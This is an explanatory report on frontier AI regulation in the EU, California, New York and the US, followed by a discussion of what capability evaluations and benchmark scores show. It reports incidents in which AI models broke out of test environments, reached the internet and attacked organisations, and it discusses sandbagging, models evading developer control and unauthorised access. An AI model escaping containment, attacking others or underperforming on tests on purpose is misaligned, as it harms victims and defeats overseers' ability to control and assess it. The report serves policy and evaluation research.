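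*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows the AI Office, when testing a model, to ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do, because a provider could otherwise learn the test questions and train later models on them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

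The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice" and intends to use its enforcement powers where those discussions are not enough. Negotiation had some effect even before August. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months and that Anthropic agreed in June.

The first serious dispute under the new powers concerns testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026)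 quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could open in December or January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", but Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development*, release or use. If the exclusion prevails, a company could be legally required to run dangerous tests on a model before release without being required by the Act to run them safely. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

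### California's duty to describe

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report when they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

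The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 US order. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

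- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but it does not require any particular evaluation. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results before deploying a model. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

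A large developer must then comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company writes that it will run an uplift trial before every major release, the state can penalise it for skipping one. If it writes only that it will assess biological risks by appropriate methods, the attorney general will struggle to prove a breach. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague. Public criticism and the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk discourage vagueness.

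SB 53 also covers models used only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The office cannot check them by testing the model, because the law gives no California agency the power to demand access to a model.

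The legislature acknowledged this limited aim in its findings, which *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. It wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for proof. The law is supposed to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and it gives government bodies a role in checking their claims.

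The year's events supported the case for gathering evidence. Singer and colleagues note that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns" now that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

They find the law's provisions for verification underdeveloped. They argue that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test models and judge companies' claims about them, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state still had several basic choices to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident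 reports. The choice about detail may decide how much anyone can verify, because a two-paragraph framework gives an official much less to check than two hundred pages of test methods.

Singer and colleagues nevertheless call the law "a critical first step". Their inside knowledge of the field helps with questions of implementation, but some of them also have a stake in the answers. Ziosi helped draft the EU Code as a vice-chair. One member of the writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

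### New York's law, from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has become law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

The changes brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead relies on disclosure and on the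 developer's own framework, which Davis Polk says large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to".

New York may still be stricter than California in practice. The state's Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers, gets broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that authority to ask for more detail than developers would volunteer.

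Both state laws face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to follow both laws unless a court or Congress overrides them.

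### Executive Order 14409: a classified test for volunteers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the rescinded Biden order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. Section 3 of the new order sets out a multi-step process.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test tasks, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tasks measure what they should.

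The agencies also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. Unlike the definitions in the EU and California, this one does not depend on the amount of computing power used in training, so a small model that was unusually good at breaking into networks could qualify when a much larger one that was poor at it would not.

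A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". This limited release may come well before the public one. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

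The government and the developer together choose partner organisations that will get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders fix them before an attacker with a similar model exploits them. A high score on the benchmark can therefore get a model into use sooner, at least among defenders.

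Section 3 does not stop a developer from releasing a covered model to everyone on the same day. The order expressly rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials want to know which models are powerful enough to be worth an early look, and a rule-in claim is enough for that. A model below the threshold has not been declared safe, and the benchmark provides no evidence about biological weapons.

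A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or a starting date. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard.

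The US standards agency NIST had the leading role in testing under the 2023 order but has only a consulting role in this one. Its testing institute works with developers by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying advanced models. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses. The UK government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

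### The regimes compared

| | Who must test | Which capabilities | To what standard | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Providers of models with systemic risk, plus outside evaluators with some exceptions | Those relevant to weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and other risks the provider identifies | State of the art, with rules on rigour and elicitation | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | The provider must make the risk acceptable before proceeding; the Commission can restrict the model or fine the provider |
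| **California's SB 53** | Nobody directly; large developers must follow their own frameworks | Those that could lead to a catastrophe as the law defines it | The developer's own | The public gets summaries; a state office gets those on internal use | Whatever the framework promises; up to $1 million for a violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer's own, plus any state rules | The public and the state regulator | Whatever the framework promises; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
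| **Executive Order 14409** | The government, with developers who volunteer | Cyber capabilities | A classified benchmark | The government, which shares assessments "as appropriate" | Early access for the government and trusted partners; no power to stop release |
| **Seoul commitments** | The companies that signed | Those that each company links to severe risks | The company's own | The public, except for sensitive details | Safeguards or, in the extreme, no deployment; no penalty |

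Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial and finds that its new model raises novices' success at one step in making a pathogen from 30% to 45%. A signatory of the EU Code must compare that result with its own risk tiers. If it cannot show that the risk is acceptable, it must keep the model off the European market until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. In California, a large developer could release the model the next day if its framework allowed this and it published a summary of the assessment. The result would be irrelevant to the US federal scheme, which measures only cyber capabilities.

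In Europe, a developer that never ran the trial would need other state-of-the-art evidence about biological weapons, and the AI Office could ask to see that evidence or run its own tests on the model. In California, the developer would have broken the law only if it had promised a trial in its framework.

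## What does it mean to say that a model is able to do something?

Evaluators can agree on every result of a test and still disagree about what the model is able to do. Suppose a model refuses nine requests for ransomware and writes a working program on the tenth. One evaluator concludes that the model is able to write ransomware. Another says it copied the program from its training data. A third says it complied only because someone had removed a filter. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a definition that could settle such disputes.

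### Three requirements

Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. An examiner first has to decide which vases to show him and which answers count as right. The examiner must also fix the *background conditions*, such as the lighting, the time allowed for each vase and whether Kevin may pick it up. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities.

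The crudest test would be to show Kevin one vase and credit him with the ability if he gets it right. Harding and Sharadin use this test's failings to derive three requirements for any account of capabilities.

*Reliability* comes first, because a correct answer might be a lucky guess. The paper gives the example of a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any text at all, including working ransomware, but it would be silly to say it is able to write ransomware. The paper sets no minimum success rate, and it accepts that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single case might be enough to cause concern.

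Two models with the same success rate can also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates tasks that a model never solves from tasks that it solves only sometimes. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks four times. The first solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The second solves nine tasks on some attempts but not all four. Both could score 60%, but an attacker who can keep trying would get more from the second.

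The second requirement for a good account of capability is that it separate *competence from performance*. A person who performs worse in dim light hasn't lost the skill. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know of their language from what they say on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction too. A model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, but on a good account its capability is the same in both cases.

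*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. It describes an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second test, because the first also required an explicit judgement about grammar.

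The software around a model can also cause failures. Language models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model processes it. The paper compares the mistake to a problem of perception, which shows little about the model's ability to reason.

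The third requirement is *non-coincidence*. Kevin could classify every vase correctly and still be unable to spot a forgery. He might have memorised these particular vases, or be picking out the ones in the worst condition, which happen to be the fakes. A test should have some way of detecting this.

### The orthodox analysis, and why it fails

On a simple definition that meets the first two requirements, a model is able to do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, a term they take from work on human abilities by Mandelkern and colleagues (2017). They think most machine-learning practitioners assume it. The definition handles bad prompts well, because a failure under one prompt doesn't count against the model if another prompt works.

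Treating any correct output as proof of ability credits models with too much. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, followed by the same question, and the model happens to output 57.

An evaluator could extend the trick to every sum by putting the answer in each prompt. The model would then reliably give the right answer, so on the orthodox analysis it would be able to add, even though it only copies. By the same reasoning, any model that can repeat text would be able to design a weapon if the user included the design in the prompt.

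### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across the test questions, the model succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

In this account, "trying" is shorthand for the part about explanation. The idea comes from an analysis of human ability that goes back to G. E. Moore in 1910, in which a person can do something if they would do it if they chose to. J. L. Austin objected in 1956 that a golfer who tries to hole a short putt and misses may still have been able to hole it. The word "reliably" allows for that case, since one miss does not disprove an ability. An explanation of a model's output is good if it correctly predicts what the model would have produced from a different input, so "trying"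 does not require the model to have intentions.

This leads to a test with two parts. An output is directed at X if:

- the output changes when the evaluator changes something in the input that matters to X
- the output stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't matter to X

A model asked "What is 23 + 34?" might answer 57 because it is adding, because it was instructed to output 57, or because it produced that number at random. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model instructed to output 57 will still answer 57. If the evaluator instead asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", a model that is adding will still answer 57, but one producing random numbers will probably give a different answer. The evaluator can also test directly whether the model is following the instruction, by changing the 57 in it to 61 and checking whether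 the model then answers 61.

If a model answers 67 by mistake but otherwise responds to changes as a model that adds would, its wrong answer is still an attempt to add, and the failure counts against it.

Taken literally, though, the two parts are not enough. A model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782. Its answer would change with the numbers and stay the same when the question was reworded, just as if it were adding. Harding and Sharadin say that evaluators need to find changes for which the competing explanations predict different results. Changing the question to 24 + 33 would work here, because the sum is still 57 but the product rises to 792. But the evaluator must already have thought of multiplication to choose that question. A model that deliberately gave answers one too high could also pass, and the evaluator would mistake sandbagging for poor arithmetic.

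### The protocol, step by step

The definition leads to a procedure for evaluating a model:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many test questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every question to the model and record its outputs.
4. Apply a test for trying, registered in advance, and discard every output that isn't directed at X.
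5. Conclude that the model is able to do X if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. If there is no such set, conclude that it is not able to.

The advance registration in step 4 matters because an evaluator could otherwise dismiss any awkward failure as a case of not trying.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks that involve exploiting a software flaw, first as plain requests and then with a few worked examples in the prompt. These invented results show how much the discarding can change:

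| Prompt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate, all tasks | Success rate, attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50 | 45 | 22.5% | 90% |
| With worked examples | 180 | 153 | 76.5% | 85% |

An evaluator who used only the plain request and counted refusals as failures would report a success rate of 22.5%, and a reader might think the model was weak. But the model succeeded in 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only a narrow range of questions, and the 50 tasks it attempted here may have been the easy ones. The second row is therefore better evidence of the capability, even though its rate is slightly lower.

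The two rows also illustrate a distinction between kinds of prompting. On this view, worked examples mainly get a model to try the task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it does try.

Non-attempts include giving up as well as refusing. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that agents sometimes went on to achieve things they had described in their notes as impossible. But a regulator also wants to know how often a model tries, and discarding the non-attempts removes that information. Harding and Sharadin suggest reporting it separately, as a propensity.

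In step 5, evaluators can support a claim that a model is able to do a task (a rule-in claim) by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds. To support a claim that the model is unable to do the task (a rule-out claim), they have to search for such conditions and find none, so the strength of the claim is limited by how thorough the search was.

One recommendation for comparing two models is to find the best conditions for each, even if that means using different prompts. This matters for the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which depends partly on benchmark scores. A prompt that suited the earlier model could make a more capable new model look no better.

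### What counts as the model

The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every token that might come next. Users reach this function only through other software, which divides the text into tokens and uses the scores to choose the next one. The developer may also add hidden instructions, content filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function, defined by its architecture and weights, and treat everything else as background conditions.

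The paper acknowledges that the line between a model and its scaffolding is largely a convention. Its guiding principle is to treat a feature as part of the model if that feature stays the same in every evaluation. When the scaffolding becomes complex enough, the paper would count the model and scaffolding together as a new model.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, show why it matters where one draws the line. They describe how language models that had failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well once developers added steps for explicit reasoning and checking. The combined system could play, whereas the models without those steps could not. The EU Code's rule on realistic tools partly deals with this.

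If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output before a user saw it, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model still has the *general* ability to produce such outputs but lacks the *deployment-specific* ability. They compare the model to a person who can't break a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap but is still able to break vases in general.

An evaluator tests a deployment-specific ability by keeping fixed whatever the developer controls and varying only what users can change, which for a chatbot is usually the prompt. The test questions should also resemble those the model will be given in use. For a model with downloadable weights, the two kinds of ability are nearly the same, because any user can remove the filter.

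President Biden's 2023 order concerned a model's general ability, regardless of safeguards, whereas the EU Code in effect calls for companies to report both general ability and what the model can do as deployed. A company that reported only the deployment result could truthfully say that its product was unable to help with an attack, but that result would not show what someone who stole the weights could do with the model.

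Memorised answers count differently under the two notions. If Kevin has memorised every vase that his employer sells, he can do his job without any general ability to detect forgeries. Likewise, a model that recites a recipe for a known toxin has not shown that it can design toxins, but the recipe may still work. Regulators therefore need to choose X carefully. An evaluator should ignore a recited recipe as a coincidental success if X is "design a new toxin", but should count it if X is "supply a working recipe for a known toxin".

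### A model that has learned to refuse

Developers often teach models to refuse requests by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights towards the preferred ones. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this changes how often the model tries a task but not how often it succeeds when it tries. The training changes the weights little compared with pre-training, and common algorithms penalise large departures from the original model. Users can get round the refusals with the right prompt, and further training can easily undo them, even unintentionally.

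Further training, or fine-tuning, is awkward as evidence of what a model can do because, strictly speaking, it produces a different model. But if very little fine-tuning, relative to the original training, is enough to make a model succeed at X, that is indirect evidence that the original model could already do X. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the capability is to bring out. They don't say how much is too much, and they don't think there is a sharp line between fine-tuning a model and training a new one. The 2023 order was vague in the same way, because it covered models that could "easily" be modified to become dangerous.

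Now suppose that the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that it had lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that *if* it tried, it would succeed, in which case the conditional analysis would wrongly count the model as able. Roderick Chisholm (1964) and Keith Lehrer (1968) made this objection to the analysis of human abilities. In Lehrer's example, a man has such a horror of red sweets that he can't bring himself to choose one, so he isn't able to take one, even though he would if he chose to.

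Harding and Sharadin respond with an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues: a model is able to do X only if some action is *practically available* to it and trying that action would typically lead it to do X. They measure availability by the total probability the model gives to outputs that would carry out the action. A model perfectly trained to avoid hate speech gives almost no probability to any output that would lead to hate speech, so it lacks the ability to produce it.

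Philosophers still disagree about whether the amendment makes the analysis work for human beings. The amended analysis gives a sensible answer for models, but a regulator would have to decide how improbable a response must be before the model counts as unable to produce it. An attacker who can automate requests might get a one-in-100,000 response within a day.

*An argument against conditional accounts of ability* uses a case about saving miners to raise a different difficulty. Two people can each do something that would in fact save the miners, but neither has "saving the miners" as an option to choose. The conditional analysis implies that only one of them can save the miners, but the post argues that no useful sense of "can" separates them. It adds that requiring a high success rate across possible situations does not solve the problem.

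In a comparable case, neither of two models knows a password, but one happens to favour the right guess. Requiring reliability across many questions seems to help here, because the lucky guess would fail on the next password. It helps less if the concern is a single target, such as one bank's network.

### Behaviour that fits several explanations

The test for trying also has limits that Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. It requires changing the input without changing the task, which some tasks may not allow. An evaluator can reword a sum freely, but any change to the sentence in a translation test may call for a different translation. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to be sure that the model isn't reciting a memorized answer.

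Even where the test works, behaviour alone may not reveal how a model succeeds. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of Maha, who has to drive to her children's school from a place she has never started from before. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happened to work. She could also have a perfect map and fail to arrive because of roadworks.

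Addition is a similar case. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could store every sum and pass any behavioural test of two-digit addition. Millière and Rathkopf would deny that such a model is competent at addition, because a stored table can't be applied to new cases. They would call a model competent if it used a general method, even a method that no human uses. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient, at least about Kevin. They would say he was able to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase there is.

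For a regulator concerned with harm, it seems right to say that a model can do a task if it gets the right results by any method, since an attack does the same damage however the model arrived at it. The method matters when predicting how the model will do on harder tasks. A model that has learned a general method for adding two-digit numbers can probably add three-digit numbers too, while one that has memorized a table of two-digit sums can't.

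Researchers can sometimes find out how a model does a task by examining its internal activity. van Duijn and colleagues describe a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using the board to choose them. This is stronger evidence than a long list of correct moves, but getting it requires access to the model's weights, and so far it comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks. van Duijn and colleagues find almost no such evidence for agents, which regulators worry about most.

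### Rival accounts since 2024

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed alternative. It treats a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of glass. Measuring fragility means finding out how the chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow, and measuring a capability likewise means finding out how the chance of success falls as the task becomes more demanding. The paper writes this relationship as *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), the probability of behaviour *v* given features of the situation, *π*, and properties of the system, *θ*.

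For addition, *π* might include the number of digits. For a cyberattack, it might include how many flaws an attacker has to exploit in sequence and how new those flaws are. The evaluator must propose which features matter, measure them independently of the model's scores, then vary them and record the results.

Propensities have the same form as capabilities, except that the features concern incentives, such as whether the request sounds benevolent or whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the model. Harding and Sharadin would discard a refusal because the model didn't attempt the task, whereas Voudouris and colleagues would study how refusals vary with incentives, separately from how success varies with difficulty.

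Voudouris and colleagues also propose a way to assess a model that never shows the dangerous behaviour under any ethically acceptable test. The evaluator measures its performance on harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolates to the dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without testing it to failure. The main difficulty is showing that the harmless and dangerous tasks share the features that make them difficult, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what those features are.

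Their approach suits rules with thresholds better than a yes-or-no definition does, because it can show the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail. The EU Code's capability tiers call for this kind of answer. But for now, evaluators can use Harding and Sharadin's protocol on many tasks for which the difficulty-based approach has no tested measure of difficulty.

Other recent papers use narrower working definitions:

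- *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol".
- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a probability of success above a set minimum, within a limited computing budget, to exclude lucky guesses.
- *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar questions, since a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the scoring.
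- *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's success at a task when it works unaided, when the evaluator supplies correct answers to the earlier steps and when the evaluator supplies false ones.

The last of these helps show which step of a task a model fails at. Suppose a model has to read two figures from a chart and add them, and gets the total wrong. If it gets the total right when the evaluator supplies the figures, its weakness is in reading charts.

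Defining capability by a stated protocol appeals to lawyers because anyone can check the result. But it removes the distinction between competence and performance. A model that fails with a small token budget and succeeds with a larger one lacks the capability under one protocol and has it under the other. A developer free to choose the protocol could rule out a dangerous capability by running an inadequate test.

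### What a user can do with the model

All of these definitions concern what a model or system can do. Yet both President Biden's order and the EU Code refer to lowering the barriers for people who want to cause harm, which is about what a *user* can do with a model. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware by using a model that can't create it on its own, but they leave the question of what users can do to another paper. Conversely, a model may give a correct laboratory procedure that a novice lacks the manual skill to carry out.

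One could extend the conditional analysis to users by asking whether a person with the model would reliably succeed if they tried. An uplift trial comes close to testing this, since its participants are trying. But it measures only how well they perform during the trial. Novices who have had a model for an afternoon may use it badly, and might do much better after three months of practice.

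## What does a high score show?

Suppose a model completes 40 of 50 tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. An evaluator would like to conclude that the model can exploit such flaws, which is a rule-in claim. The score supports this conclusion only if the tasks were well chosen. A regulator may want to conclude that releasing the model would lead to more successful attacks, which also requires evidence about how people would act after the release.

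### What 40 successes in 50 tasks can show

The 50 tasks are a sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used, and another 50 would probably have produced a different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives an interval of about 67% to 89% for 40 successes in 50 tasks. With 400 successes in 500 tasks, the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%.

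The wide interval barely weakens the rule-in claim, since a model that exploits two-thirds of the flaws it is given is still dangerous. The width matters more when an evaluator compares models. A second model with 45 successes would have an interval of 79% to 96%, and the difference between the two scores could easily be due to chance. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption relies partly on such comparisons.

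The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks at random and independently. If the 50 tasks are five versions of each of ten flaws, the true uncertainty is closer to that of a ten-task test. The interval also covers only tasks like those in the sample, so one calculated from 50 hacking-competition puzzles does not apply to a bank's own software.

Few benchmarks meet the assumption of random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17% used any random sampling. About 12% consisted entirely of data that was easy to get, and another 27% used such data for some of their questions. One of the paper's examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle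 larger numbers.

### When a finite test can certify a capability

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, treats a capability as a summary of a model's performance over a whole family of tasks. It proves some general results about when an evaluator can establish that summary by seeing only how the model does on particular test items.

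A finite test is enough to estimate a model's *average* performance. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from the family the claim is about, the number needed depends on how precise the estimate must be, not on how the model works. About 400 tasks give a margin of error of five percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

A claim often covers several settings, such as the software of hospitals, banks and power companies. If the settings have nothing in common, the evaluator must test each one separately, and the total grows in proportion to their number, *m*. If the same flaws occur in all of them, only in different proportions, the evaluator can draw tasks from one shared pool and reweight the results. A flaw that is twice as common in hospitals as in the pool counts double in the estimate for hospitals. Wu and his co-authors prove that the number of tests this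 requires is at most of the order of

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²

*δ* is the accepted chance that at least one estimate misses its margin, and *V*, the chi-squared radius, measures how far the settings differ from the best possible shared pool. *V* is zero when all the settings are identical. When *V* is small, going from ten settings to a hundred adds little work, because *m* enters the formula only through its logarithm. When *V* is large, tasks that are rare in the pool carry very large weights, so a few results can dominate an estimate.

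A high score on a sample of tasks does not establish that a model succeeds on *every* task. Imagine two models and a family of 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. One model never fails, and the other fails only on a single block of 2,001 consecutive inputs. An evaluator who runs 137 million tests has at least a three-in-four chance of missing the block, in which case the two models' results look the same. Any estimate the evaluator then gives of the total number of failures will be wrong by more than 1,000 for at least one of the models.

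Wu and colleagues show that no evaluator limited to *T* tests can reliably count a model's failures to within *M* if the model's inputs are *n* bits long and *T*(2*M* + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^*n*. This holds even if the evaluator knows that the model is a fairly simple circuit. They prove the result for circuits and expect something similar to hold for neural networks.

The exception is a model whose behaviour on some inputs is connected to its behaviour on others. Suppose the evaluator knows that a model always computes a parity function, which reports whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. If the model uses the wrong bits, it will be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will reveal the error. Evidence about a model's internal method, of the kind researchers obtained from the small Othello model, could in principle show such a connection.

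The impossibility result barely weakens the claim that a model can exploit software flaws, since 2,001 failures in a trillion is a negligible rate. But it does mean that a perfect score cannot show that a model will *always* do arithmetic correctly or *always* obey a rule. The positive result is also limited in practice, because Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the full family of tasks. Nobody can list every way to attack a network, so an evaluator has to argue that the tasks tested represent the capability.

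### Whether the tasks measure the capability

Construct validity is how well a test measures the capability its designers intended. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. If a reasoning test mostly measures factual knowledge, a model can score high without reasoning well.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts picked the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how they were scored and what its authors concluded. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first, so the percentages are approximate.

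Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers academic conferences, so it leaves out tests published in specialist journals and tests that companies released without peer review. It therefore isn't direct evidence about the quality of the dangerous-capability tests that developers and governments run.

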